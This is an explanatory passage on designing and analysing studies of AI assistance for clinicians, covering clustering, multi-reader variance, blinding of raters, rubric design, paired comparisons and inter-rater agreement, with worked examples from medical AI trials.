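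Allocating whole clinics requires more patients because patients at the same clinic resemble each other. They see the same staff and often live in the same area, so 100 patients from one clinic provide less information than 100 patients from 100 clinics. With m patients per clinic, a trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many patients as one that allocates them individually, where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clinics. If 20 clinics have 100 patients each and ρ is 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 2,000 patients provide about as much information as 336 allocated individually. Adding clinics helps much more than adding patients to the same clinics.

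With few clinics, chance can also leave the groups badly matched. One remedy is a stepped-wedge trial, in which every clinic starts without the AI and switches to it on a randomly chosen date, so each clinic can be compared with itself. Novak and colleagues cite the protocol for such a trial of AI that helps decide which head scans to read first. But most of the assisted work comes later than the unassisted work, so the analysis has to allow for other changes over that time, such as new staff or a bad flu season.

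### What the AI has to beat

The result also depends on what resources the unassisted readers can use. If they have none, the AI's measured benefit includes anything they could have found with a quick search. Goh et al. and Everett et al. both let unassisted physicians use Google and medical reference sites, so their trials measure what the AI adds to the tools doctors already have.

Those tools change over time. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, 32% of participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the trial by Everett and colleagues about a year later. As more doctors consult chatbots, a comparison group without AI will be less useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy a new assistant. The genomics study dealt with this by including a general model, DeepSeek, as a separate condition. If the specialised assistant is better than no help but no better than the general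 model, a clinic has little reason to pay extra for it.

Sometimes an AI's draft should be compared with a person's draft. In a study by He and colleagues, cardiologists corrected a first tracing of the heart made by either software or a human sonographer. Having any draft may make the task easier, so a comparison with unaided cardiologists could not have separated that benefit from the quality of the software's draft.

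Researchers can also score the AI's answers without any reader, which does not measure assistance but helps explain the result. If assisted readers do worse than the AI alone, they may be rejecting good advice or struggling with the software. If they do better than both the AI alone and the unassisted readers, the readers and the AI are both contributing. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the assisted physicians' scores. The physicians benefited from the AI, but the trial did not show that they improved on its answers.

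An AI-alone score can also show how much room there is for improvement. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the algorithm alone had an AUC of 0.85 and that ideally combining its predictions with the radiologists' judgements would raise this to 0.88. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the algorithm lacked, even though they did not combine it well with the algorithm's predictions.

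The AI should do the same cases under the same rules as the readers. Everett and colleagues asked physicians for three next steps, but their system produced seven and had not been told to rank them. The raters scored the first three. The AI's answers also varied between attempts, so the researchers scored five attempts at each case. Written cases favour the AI because someone has already questioned and examined the patient.

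### Why more cases can't replace more readers

In a multi-reader, multi-case study, several readers each judge several cases. Researchers usually want the results to apply to other readers and other cases, so they have to allow for both kinds of variation. If every reader does every case with and without the AI, the uncertainty in the average difference is:

variance = reader variance / R + case variance / C + residual variance / (R × C)

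R is the number of readers and C the number of cases. Reader variance and case variance are how much the AI's benefit varies between readers and between cases. The residual is all other variation, such as a reader's inconsistency on a particular case or noise in the scoring. The square root of the total is the standard error, roughly how far a study's estimate tends to fall from the true effect.

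Suppose readers score between 0 and 1 on each case, and the three variances are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.36. With 5 readers and 100 cases, the total is 0.002 + 0.0009 + 0.00072 = 0.00362, and the standard error is 0.060. The table's last column shows the standard error a researcher would get by wrongly treating every reader's result on every case as independent.

| Readers | Cases | Correct standard error | If every result were independent |
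|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.060 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.046 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.040 | 0.015 |

Using ten times as many cases reduces the standard error from 0.060 to 0.046, while using four times as many readers instead reduces it to 0.040 with less than half the work. With only five readers, no number of cases can bring it below 0.045, because those five people may benefit from the AI more or less than others would. Hiring more raters to score each piece of work reduces only the scoring noise in the residual.

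Treating the results as independent hides this problem. If the AI raised the average score by 0.08 in the study with 5 readers and 100 cases, that calculation would give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.14, which looks like clear evidence of a benefit. The correct standard error gives an interval from about −0.04 to 0.20, which includes zero. Even that interval is too narrow, because five readers are not enough to estimate the reader variance well. The lung study's 10,528 readings came from just eight pathologists, so the same caution applies there.

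Two standard methods make the correct calculation for measures such as the AUC. The Obuchowski-Rockette method calculates each reader's accuracy with and without the AI, then compares the averages, allowing for the related errors that readers tend to make when they judge the same cases. The Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method leaves out one case at a time to find how much each case contributes to each reader's accuracy, then analyses those contributions by reader, case and condition. Hillis and Schartz explain that the two methods can give the same answer when every reader judges every case with and without the AI, and that Obuchowski-Rockette is more general. Novak and colleagues used Obuchowski-Rockette for the head scans.

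Both methods let researchers choose how widely their conclusions should apply. Using the MRI data, Hillis and Schartz found that a study with five readers needs 213 cases for its results to apply to other radiologists, but only 126 for them to apply to those five alone. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough to generalize to other radiologists. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, preferably more, for studies that aim to do so. The aneurysm study had two readers, so its results are best read as describing only those two radiologists.

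Studies of open-ended work often have the opposite problem, with many readers but few cases. Everett and colleagues had 70 physicians but only six cases. They treated the physicians as a sample from a larger group and the cases as fixed, so their confidence intervals do not account for how the AI might do on other cases. They also randomized whole sessions of up to five physicians rather than individuals, and their analysis did not account for anything the physicians in a session had in common.

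To choose the numbers, researchers start with the smallest difference that would matter in practice and estimate the variances from a pilot or a similar study. Novak and colleagues wanted an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in the AUC, and calculated that 30 readers would need at least 135 scans. If researchers cannot get enough readers or cases, it is better to find out before the study than to end up with a confidence interval that includes both a useful benefit and no benefit.

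## How are raters kept from knowing which work was AI-assisted?

Recruiting more readers and cases makes a result more precise, but it doesn't remove a prejudice that the raters share. Suppose assisted and unassisted treatment plans are equally good, but the raters distrust AI and take half a point off any plan they think it helped with. If they always know which plans were assisted, those plans will score half a point lower. A bigger study would only measure this false difference more precisely, and when the rating is the endpoint, there is no other result to check it against.

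Researchers can measure this kind of prejudice by changing the label on the same text. *Know Your Author* (2026) showed readers two short pieces of AI-written fiction, randomly labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written or left unlabelled. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people judged how well human and AI texts captured a literary style. They chose the AI's text 47.8% of the time when the labels were true and 61.5% when researchers swapped them. Doctors may care less about who wrote a treatment plan than readers do about who wrote a story, but researchers can't assume that doctors don't care at all.

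In medical trials, assessors who know which patients received the new treatment tend to favour it. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that when assessors of a subjective yes-or-no outcome had this knowledge, odds ratios were on average 0.64 times those in blinded trials. A bias of that size would make a useless treatment appear to cut the odds of a bad outcome by about a third. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.43 to 0.96, and the difference disappeared in analyses that mixed subjective and objective outcomes. A later review, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, rates the evidence from comparisons between trials as low certainty, but the evidence from the few comparisons of blinded and unblinded assessors within one trial as moderate certainty. An expert's rating is about as subjective as outcomes get, so blinding matters more here than in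 a study that counts deaths.

### What gives the work away

Removing the names is rarely enough, because raters may still recognise AI-written text. It may be unusually long or short, put everything under headings and bullet points, open with a stock phrase, close with a disclaimer or cite sources in a recognisable way. Some of these features remain when a doctor pastes part of a chatbot's answer into a plan.

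The simplest precaution is to have everyone fill in the same template. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) did this in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, the study that supplied the research ideas other people later carried out. Their template had fields such as the problem, the proposed method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan. Each human researcher chose a topic and the AI then produced an idea on the same topic, so the topic didn't reveal the source. People still tend to write more informally than an AI, so the researchers had a language model rewrite every idea in one style. In a small check, expert judges could then tell AI ideas from human ones only 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

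Another approach is to give raters no reason to look for AI. In *AI in the Hot Seat*, Cicek, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI systems and five early-career cardiologists 12 written emergencies, each involving a heart-attack patient in the room where doctors open blocked arteries. A cardiologist removed disclaimers and chatty filler from the AI answers and matched their format to the doctors' answers, but did not correct their medical content. Thirty experienced cardiologists scored all the answers, shown side by side in random order. The researchers told them that the study compared 12 trainees with different amounts of experience.

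ChatGPT averaged 87.4 out of 120 and the five doctors averaged 80.7, a difference that was only just statistically significant. That is a little over half a point per answer across 12 answers, each scored out of 10, so a slight preference for ChatGPT's writing style could account for all of it. Cicek and colleagues acknowledge that experienced evaluators may have noticed the AI's style, but they did not check whether any had. The prompts also told the AI systems to reason step by step, an instruction the doctors did not receive, and blinding cannot correct for that.

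Citations are harder to disguise because they are also part of the content. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 American physicians compare answers from three general AI models and OpenEvidence, a tool built for doctors. The study compared AI systems with one another, not assisted with unassisted doctors, but it also had to hide the source of each answer from raters. The physicians saw two answers at a time, in random order and identical formatting. About two-thirds saw only the text, and the rest also saw the citations. The researchers made the text-only comparison the main one because the choice of sources and the citation style could reveal which company's system had written an answer.

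OpenEvidence did better in both versions, and its lead was larger when the citations were visible. The table shows this lead as the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

| What physicians compared | Text only | Text with citations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | 35.7 |
| Clinical usefulness | 29.6 | 46.2 |
| Quality of sources | 38.8 | 59.3 |
| Ease of checking | 26.2 | 59.7 |

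Some of this increase is probably deserved, since an answer with good citations is easier to check, and some may come from physicians recognising a product they like. The design can't separate the two. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was 33.8 points among physicians who had an account with it and 22.6 among those who did not, which hints that familiarity had some effect but can't explain the whole lead. OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians, but the statistician, who had no affiliation with the company, analysed the results without knowing which system was which.

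### What the disguise costs

Rewriting can remove part of the effect a study is meant to measure. If an assistant helps doctors write discharge letters that patients can follow, and an editor then puts every letter into the same clear prose, the ratings will not show that benefit. Whether to rewrite therefore depends on how much presentation matters to the person who will use the work. It matters a great deal in a letter to a patient but hardly at all in a choice between two drugs. When researchers are unsure how much it matters, they can have one group of raters score the originals and another score the rewritten versions, much as Feng and colleagues did with citations.

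The rewriting may also change the substance. A language model that tidies a vague plan may make it more specific. In the research-ideas study, the first author read every rewritten human proposal to check that nothing had been lost. Cicek and colleagues did not change the medical content, but concede that removing filler may have changed the emphasis of some answers.

Hiding the AI from the raters also raises an ethical question. The thirty cardiologists gave written consent based on a false description, since seven of the twelve "trainees" were software. That goes further than withholding information. Scoring written scenarios carries little risk, but some doctors might refuse to spend their time evaluating a commercial AI product, and these cardiologists had no chance to. *Recommendations for Designing, Conducting, and Reporting Feeding Trials in Nutrition Research* accepts that researchers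 may conceal a trial's purpose from participants, and asks them to keep it out of the recruitment materials that an ethics committee approves. Researchers studying AI could do the same without a false story by telling raters that they will learn the study's full purpose at the end, when they can withdraw their scores. Or they could say that AI helped with some of the work without saying which, though raters would then look for it.

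### Asking raters to guess

Experts are often worse at spotting AI than they expect. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such tests, includes one in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. But the result depends on the texts and on the people, so each study needs its own test. The usual method is to ask raters, after they have scored a piece of work, whether they think AI was involved, and to let them answer "unsure". Bang's blinding index then summarises the guesses in each group, or arm, of the study:

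index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all guesses, including "unsure"

An index of 1 means that everyone guessed right, −1 that everyone guessed wrong, and 0 that right and wrong guesses were equally common. In *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025) applied the index to the cardiologists' guesses in the heart-ultrasound trial, using counts for each arm provided by the trial's investigators.

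| Who made the first tracing | Correct | Wrong | Unsure | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 557 | 427 | 756 | 0.075 |
| Sonographer | 573 | 418 | 764 | 0.088 |
| Both arms pooled | 1,130 | 845 | 1,520 | 0.08 |

(The trial's own report gives the two arms' figures the other way round.) Researchers usually accept a value between −0.2 and 0.2 as good blinding, although Muñoz Laguna and colleagues call these limits ad hoc and would rather see the estimate with its confidence interval. Here the intervals are 0.04 to 0.11 and 0.05 to 0.12. Neither includes zero, so the cardiologists guessed slightly better than chance.

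Such a leak could create a false gap between the arms. Suppose raters add half a point when they think AI was involved, subtract half a point when they think it wasn't, and change nothing when they are unsure. The false gap is then half a point times the sum of the two indices, which here is 0.5 × (0.075 + 0.088), or about 0.08 points. With both arms at the 0.2 limit, it would be 0.2 points, which is enough to matter if the AI's true effect is small. If raters always guessed right, it would be one point.

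Researchers should look at both arms, because one arm's index can't show whether the guesses depended on the treatment. In an acupuncture trial discussed in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, 33 of 44 patients who received real acupuncture thought it was real, but so did 36 of 45 who received a sham. The indices are 0.5 and −0.6. Though both are far outside the limits, their sum is only −0.1 because the guesses hardly depended on the treatment. Raters who suspected AI in all the work, assisted or not, would produce the same pattern.

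"Unsure" is an ambiguous answer, because people may choose it out of caution even when they have a fair idea. *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test* describes a surgical trial in which unsure patients were pressed to guess. Counting their guesses raised the index from 0.15 to 0.38 in one arm and lowered it from 0.31 to 0.08 in the other. The trial had only 26 patients, so a few answers could change the index a lot. Still, the same ambiguity could matter in the heart trial, where cardiologists were unsure about 43% of the scans.

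Researchers can also make the test too easy to pass. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) showed clinicians five pairs of case reports, each with one written by AI and one published, and asked which one the AI wrote. It counted clinicians as unable to tell the difference consistently if they were right about three pairs or fewer. A clinician who can spot the AI's report 70% of the time would still be counted as unable to tell nearly half the time.

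A strongly negative index is also a warning, because it suggests that raters noticed a difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, gave five physicians 62 discussions of difficult cases, half by an AI system called Dr. CaBot and half by the expert doctors who had originally presented the cases. The physicians named the right source 16 times and were unsure once, which gives a pooled index of about −0.47. People who can't tell two things apart should be right about half the time, so these physicians seem to have misread a difference they noticed. One, for example, praised the "human speech patterns" of a text by the AI. Buckley and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the physicians could not distinguish the two sources.

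The physicians also rated the AI's discussions higher. They may have assumed that the better text must be the human one, in which case the ratings are sound, or they may have been generous to texts they believed a colleague had written, in which case bias inflated the ratings.

### When a correct guess reflects quality

Guessing above chance is also ambiguous, because it can be a result of better work rather than a source of bias. If an assistant improves treatment plans, raters who expect AI to be good at the task will often guess right because the plans are better. The same thing happens in drug trials. In *Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression*, 18 patients correctly guessed that they were taking the drug, and 11 of them said it was at least partly because they felt better. *Expectancy Effects Cannot Be Neglected in MDMA-Assisted Therapy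 Research* calls unblinding benign when it comes from the treatment's benefits and malicious when it comes from side effects, and recommends recording the cause. Raters can likewise give a reason for each guess, which helps separate benign reasons, such as "it caught the drug interaction", from malicious ones, such as "it used too many bullet points".

Some researchers adjust the results for the guesses. The simplest way is to compare assisted and unassisted work only where raters made the same guess about both. Szigeti, Nutt and colleagues (2023) developed a more elaborate method for trials of tiny doses of psychedelic drugs in *The difference between ‘placebo group’ and ‘placebo control’*. They sorted the results into four sets by treatment and guess, then drew new samples in which exactly half the guesses were correct, to imitate a perfectly blinded trial. In simulated trials of a useless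 drug, where patients recognised the drug by its side effects and expected it to work, the ordinary analysis showed a benefit in 78% of trials and the adjusted analysis in 3%.

That simulation assumes that raters' guesses come from side effects. If the guesses come from the quality of the work, the adjustment can erase a real benefit. Suppose good plans score 8 and ordinary plans score 6, and that 60 of 100 assisted plans are good, compared with 40 of 100 unassisted ones. The averages are 7.2 and 6.8, so the AI adds 0.4. Suppose also that raters score fairly but guess "AI" for every good plan and "no AI" for every ordinary one. Assisted and unassisted plans would then both score 8 in the group guessed to be AI-assisted and 6 in the other group, so either method of adjustment would show that the AI made no difference.

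An effect that disappears after adjustment may therefore have been prejudice or a real improvement, and only the raters' reasons can help to show which. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* warns that no analysis can reliably remove this kind of bias once it has entered a trial. A result is more reassuring when it is similar whatever the raters guessed. In the heart trial, cardiologists tended to make fewer large corrections to the AI's tracings whether they thought a tracing came from software or a person, or had no idea.

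## How do experts score work when many answers are acceptable?

Blinding keeps raters from judging a plan by its source, but they still have to decide what deserves credit. When several plans are acceptable, a rater who gives credit only for the plan they would have chosen will mark down good doctors who chose differently. Researchers can avoid this by writing a rubric that gives points for every acceptable answer, or by asking an expert which of two answers is better.

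### Writing a rubric in rounds

Experts often write rubrics through a Delphi process, which is meant to stop the most senior or talkative person from deciding everything. Each expert first proposes answers that should earn credit. An organiser merges the proposals into one list, and the experts privately rate each item, for example from 1 (worthless) to 9 (essential). The organiser then circulates the ratings and the reasons for them without names, and the experts rate the items again. They repeat this until they reach the level of agreement they chose at the start.

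Suppose an item goes into the rubric only if at least four of five experts rate it 7 or higher. In the first round, the experts rate a thyroid test 8, 7, 9, 5 and 3, so it is left out. The expert who gave it a 3 explains that severe illness can distort the result, and another replies that an overactive thyroid is easy to miss. In the second round, they rate it 8, 7, 8, 7 and 4, so the test goes into the rubric, although one expert still objects.

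*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a management trial by Goh and colleagues, used a modified Delphi process to develop its scoring rubrics. Each of the five written cases had its own panel of one research team member, two generalists and two specialists in the relevant field. The panel gave points for every answer it considered reasonable. The researchers then tested the rubrics on answers from ten people. The three graders marked these answers separately, then met to agree on how to apply the rubrics. The paper does not report how many rounds the panels held or how much agreement they required, which makes the process harder to repeat.

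One rubric appears in full in the supplement to *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. It covers the case of a 72-year-old woman who has emergency gallbladder surgery and then develops atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. Her doctor has to decide whether to give her a full dose of an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots but makes bleeding more likely.

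| Question | What earns points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| What else would you do after three brief episodes? | Low-dose clot prevention (1), a thyroid test (1), up to two other steps such as a heart ultrasound (1 each) | 4 |
| Would you start a full-dose anticoagulant after a two-hour episode, and what would influence you? | Starting it (2), the patient's preferences (2), a stroke-risk score (2), up to three other factors (1 each) | 9 |
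| If you did, which drug would you choose? | Any of five drugs (3), or a heparin drip (1) | 3 |
| Would you send her home with a heart monitor, and how would you use it? | Yes (1), a suitable type (1), reasons for the choice (up to 2), uses of the results (up to 3) | 7 |

The limits on each item stop a physician from collecting points by listing more and more tests, but the rubric still mostly rewards coverage. Only 2 of the 23 points depend on whether the physician would start the anticoagulant, so someone who refused could score 21, or 91%. The rubric gives no credit for a well-argued refusal, even though it accepts five drugs.

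The supplement includes one answer that scored 21 and another, about a fifth as long, that scored 8. The physician who wrote the shorter answer lost 2 points because they would not have started the anticoagulant so soon after surgery. Most of the remaining 11 points of difference came from tests and considerations that this physician did not mention.

### How much of the gain came from writing more?

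The 92 physicians in the trial scored 6.5 percentage points higher with GPT-4 (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2), or about one and a half points on the 23-point rubric. The estimate is slightly smaller than the 7.3 percentage point gap between the raw averages because the analysis accounts for differences between physicians and between cases. Physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case than the average of eleven and a half minutes without it.

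For the journal version, Goh and colleagues tested their earlier concern that the gain came merely from longer answers. Answers scored about 0.3 points higher for each extra 100 characters. Adjusting for length reduced the gain to 3.7 points (interval 0.7 to 6.7), and adjusting for both length and time reduced it to 3.3 points (interval 0.4 to 6.1).

Adjusting for length does not show that 3.7 points of the gain were real and the rest was padding. A physician needs extra words to mention a useful test, so the adjustment removes some of the benefit it is supposed to isolate. It also compares physicians who may not be alike, since an unassisted physician who writes a long answer may be unusually conscientious, while one with GPT-4 may have pasted much of it. Random allocation made the two groups comparable as a whole, but not the physicians who wrote equally long answers. The researchers also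 chose this analysis after the trial, so it is best treated as a check on the main result.

A better approach is to limit the answers in advance, for example by asking for the three most important steps and scoring only those. Physicians then have to set priorities, as they would in a clinic. Goh and colleagues suggest adding a group that has to pause and reconsider without AI, to test whether GPT-4 helps mainly by slowing people down. Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* that the extra two minutes could have gone to either useful thought or checking the AI.

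A completeness score is also a poor guide to safety if mistakes don't lower it. When GPT-4 answered the heart case by itself, it recommended suitable drugs but based its choice partly on the patient's "CKD stage II", a mild form of kidney disease that the case does not mention. The rubric gives full marks for the drugs and has no way to deduct points for the invented disease.

The researchers therefore had one grader, who did not know which group an answer came from, rate the potential for harm separately. The grader rated the likelihood of harm as medium or high in 12.7% of responses with GPT-4 and 14.3% without it, and as high in 4.2% with GPT-4 and 2.9% without it. The grader rated the potential harm as severe in 7.7% of responses with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it. Neither the rubric scores nor the harm ratings support the claim in *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025), a press release from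 one of the hospitals involved, that physicians using chatbots "made safer decisions".

### Why did the diagnostic trial find so little?

The same group's earlier trial, which tested diagnosis, found a difference of only 2 points, 76% against 74%. But that trial was too small to rule out a gain of 6.5 points, so we can't conclude that GPT-4 helped physicians choose treatments but not make diagnoses.

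If the effects really did differ, the scoring may partly explain why. In the diagnostic trial, Goh and colleagues limited physicians to three possible diagnoses and three next steps, which left less room to gain points by listing more answers. Barone and colleagues note that the task, the information available and the way physicians used the AI could also explain the difference. A lack of room for improvement is unlikely to explain it, since GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

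The diagnostic rubric also gave at most 2 points for the final diagnosis, because it was designed to measure reasoning. When the researchers analyzed the final diagnosis separately, the odds of getting it at least partly right were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4. The interval, from 0.9 to 4.0, includes both no effect and a large one. The total score alone would not show that GPT-4 might have greatly improved final diagnoses.

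### Choosing between two answers

A rater can read an assisted and an unassisted answer to the same case and choose the better one, instead of scoring each answer. Nobody has to list every acceptable answer beforehand. A rater's strictness also matters less, because the same person judges both answers.

When experts choose the better of two answers, the one they choose may still be bad. A count of their preferences also ignores how much better each answer was. Imagine 100 cases in which the assisted plan is slightly clearer in 60 and the unassisted plan is better in 40, including five where the AI led the doctor to prescribe a dangerous drug. The assisted plans win 60 to 40, but no hospital should want this AI. Researchers can help catch such problems by also asking the experts whether each answer contains a serious error.

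Raters need to be able to declare a tie, or they may choose at random or by writing style. But a tie can mean that both answers are good, that both are bad, or that the rater can't tell, so it helps to ask which. The number of ties also depends on the scoring method. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared primary care physicians with an AI system working alone in simulated consultations. Raters scored each side separately on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted the side with the higher score as preferred. Two plans that both scored 4 therefore counted as tied, even if the rater would readily have chosen one. On a typical measure, about half of the comparisons were ties or lacked a rating.

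Researchers also have to decide how to count ties. If assisted answers win 50 comparisons, lose 35 and tie 22, they win 47% of all comparisons, 59% of those with a winner, or 57% of all comparisons if each tie counts as half a win. All three figures are correct, so a report should give the numbers of wins, losses and ties.

### A trial with real heart patients

Those counts come from a trial that used both direct comparisons and separate questions about each answer. O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, tested AMIE, an experimental medical assistant from Google, on the records of 107 consecutive patients at a Stanford centre for inherited heart disease. For each patient, one of nine general cardiologists wrote an assessment with AMIE and another wrote one without it. The cardiologist with AMIE could read its assessment and ask it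 questions. Both cardiologists had the test reports and the original scans and heart tracings, but AMIE had only the reports.

One of three subspecialists then compared the two assessments of each patient, in random order and without knowing which was assisted. The subspecialist also answered yes-or-no questions about each assessment.

| What the subspecialists judged | Assisted | Unassisted |
|---|---|---|
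| Better overall | 46.7% | 32.7% |
| Better management plan | 45.8% | 29.9% |
| Better choice of further tests | 43.9% | 30.8% |
| Contained a clinically significant error | 13.1% | 24.3% |
| Left out important content | 17.8% | 37.4% |

The remaining comparisons in the first three rows were ties. Neither side had a clear lead on the diagnosis, on whether to refer the patient to a specialist centre, or on what else to ask the patient.

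The evidence for the overall preference is weaker than reported. O'Sullivan and colleagues give a P value of 0.02, meaning that a result this extreme would occur about 2% of the time if AMIE made no difference. But they used a test designed for two separate sets of cases, whereas here every win for one assessment was a loss for the other. A suitable test uses the 85 comparisons that had a winner, 50 of which went to the assisted assessment. If AMIE made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 13% of the time. The leads on management and further tests are also no longer statistically significant when analysed this way.

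The results for errors (P = 0.033) and omissions (P = 0.0021) are stronger, because the researchers analysed them with a test meant for paired data. But the test assumes that the 107 patients are independent, although only nine cardiologists wrote the assessments and three subspecialists judged them. The difference in omissions is large enough that it would probably survive a correction for this, but the difference in errors might not.

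As in the management trial, the AI's clearest benefit was completeness. O'Sullivan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, another Google model, sort the subspecialists' comments. In its report, which is in the supplement to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, Gemini counted ten complaints about missing genetic or family screening in the unassisted assessments and five in the assisted ones. Such an omission matters because a patient's relatives may have the same disease without knowing it. But the subspecialists also criticised some assisted assessments for speculating about rare conditions or giving too much detail, and one called an assessment an "info dump". Gemini was not blinded to which assessments were assisted, so its counts are only a rough guide.

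The paper's conclusion also credits AMIE with reducing unnecessary content, but its results show no significant difference.

The cardiologists said that AMIE saved them time in 50.5% of cases and slowed them down in 18.7%. Nobody reported timing them, and the METR trial of programmers showed how wrong such impressions can be. The answers also varied widely among the cardiologists. One reported a saving in every case, while two never reported any, and one of those two reported a delay in 70% of cases. The figures for each cardiologist imply that one person supplied about half of the cases in which AMIE reportedly saved more than 50% of the time.

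The cardiologists also reported that AMIE had made up something clinically significant in 6.5% of cases, not counting any inventions they missed. For example, it described an abnormality of the heart muscle that was not in the imaging report, and withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it.

The raters came from the centre where the researchers had developed AMIE's instructions. One of the centre's subspecialists had helped choose the method, and AMIE received four example assessments written by a specialist. The raters were different people, but AMIE may have helped the general cardiologists write the kind of assessment this centre prefers. Experts elsewhere might have judged the assessments differently. Because only one subspecialist judged each pair, the trial can't show how often two subspecialists would have agreed.

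The cardiologists could not question or examine the patients, who had already been referred and undergone many tests. An assistant might be less useful, or raise more false alarms, in an ordinary clinic where inherited heart disease is rare. The trial also did not follow patients to see whether the assisted plans would have led to better outcomes.

### What a score means without a pass mark

When a panel's rubric lists everything a thorough physician might reasonably mention, hardly anyone will come close to 100%, and no particular score separates good care from bad. Goh and colleagues warn against taking a management score of 43% to mean that the physicians got more than half of their decisions wrong.

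The scores can still show whether one group did better than another on the same cases, with the same rubric and graders. Physicians scored 74% on diagnosis in one trial and 36% on management in the other, but this doesn't show that they are better at diagnosis. The scores also can't tell us whether a gain of 6.5 points is worth the extra two minutes, since nobody has established what those points are worth to a patient. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence from outside the trial that their rubrics are valid.

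How the panel distributes points can change which of two answers ranks higher. In the heart case, one physician might start the anticoagulant but explain little, scoring 10 out of 23, while another might refuse to start it but list more tests and considerations, scoring 14. If the panel had made the decision to start worth 8 points instead of 2, the same answers would score 16 and 14 out of 29, and the first physician would rank higher. When an assistant mainly helps people mention more details, its measured benefit depends on how many points the panel gives for details. Researchers can show how much this matters by reporting decisions and supporting details separately.

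Experts can also set a pass mark. Before the trial, the panel could decide what a safe plan must include and what it must not, and the researchers could report the share of plans that qualify. Liévin and colleagues similarly counted the plans that specialists placed in the top two of five categories for appropriateness. At the first visit, 95% of the AI's plans met this standard, compared with 72% of the physicians' plans. These figures are easier to interpret than an average score, but they depend on where the pass mark is set. An assistant gets no credit for turning adequate plans into excellent ones, and may get none for making dangerous plans slightly less dangerous.

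### Changing the rubric after seeing the answers

A panel can't foresee every good answer. If an AI suggests something sensible that the experts overlooked, a fixed rubric gives it no credit. Adding the suggestion to the rubric later can favour the AI, even when the experts don't know who wrote each answer.

Suppose a rubric has ten items, and assisted and unassisted answers both score five points on average. After reading the answers, the experts add four reasonable suggestions that they missed when writing the rubric. Most of these come from the AI, so assisted answers contain two of them on average and unassisted answers only one. The average scores are now 7 out of 14 and 6 out of 14, which puts assisted answers ahead by 7 percentage points. The first rubric understated the AI's benefit if the new items matter to patients, but the second overstates it if they are merely plausible, because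 it gives points for saying more. The experts may find it hard to tell which is the case, because an idea can seem more obvious once they have read it in several answers.

The bias is worse if researchers choose the rubric after seeing the results. If the AI has no effect and they try five unrelated rubrics, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Rubrics applied to the same answers usually give related results, so the true chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

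Panels can use pilot answers to find what they left out of a rubric without this problem. For the diagnostic trial, Goh and colleagues collected 65 case answers from 13 people who were not in the trial, and finished revising the rubrics before it began. Some pilot participants should use the AI, or the panel will see only the kinds of answers that unassisted people give.

If a good but unexpected answer still turns up during the trial, the researchers can remove any sign of its source and, before anyone compares the groups, ask the panel whether it deserves credit. They should then rescore all the answers and publish the results under both the original and the revised rubric. If the AI helps only under the revised rubric, its benefit depends on whether the added items matter to patients.

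## What should be done when raters disagree?

Experts using the same rubric can still score the same plan differently. Before combining the scores, researchers need to know how much the experts disagree and whether the disagreement follows a pattern.

In *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026), three physicians judged 100 answers to 50 questions about hospital records. An AI model had answered each question twice, once without the records and once with a system that searched them. The study compares two AI systems rather than assisted and unassisted people, but its published counts show how raters can differ. One rater was Stinard, who built the search system. The other two were a senior physician and a resident, a doctor still in specialist training.

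| | Resident: correct | Resident: not correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior physician: correct | 35 | 4 | 39 |
| Senior physician: not correct | 30 | 31 | 61 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The two agreed on 35 + 31 = 66 answers, but some of that agreement could be luck. If they had judged at random, the senior physician accepting 39% of answers and the resident 65%, they would have agreed on 0.39 × 0.65 + 0.61 × 0.35 = 46.7% of them. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining possible agreement they achieved:

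kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.66 − 0.467) / (1 − 0.467) = 0.36

Researchers often call a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40 "fair" and one above 0.80 "almost perfect". These labels are conventions, and the table is more useful because it shows which way the raters disagreed. In 30 of the 34 conflicts, the resident accepted an answer that the senior physician rejected. The two probably had different standards for a correct answer, which clearer instructions and some practice cases might fix. If the conflicts had split evenly, close calls or carelessness would be a more likely explanation, and more raters would help.

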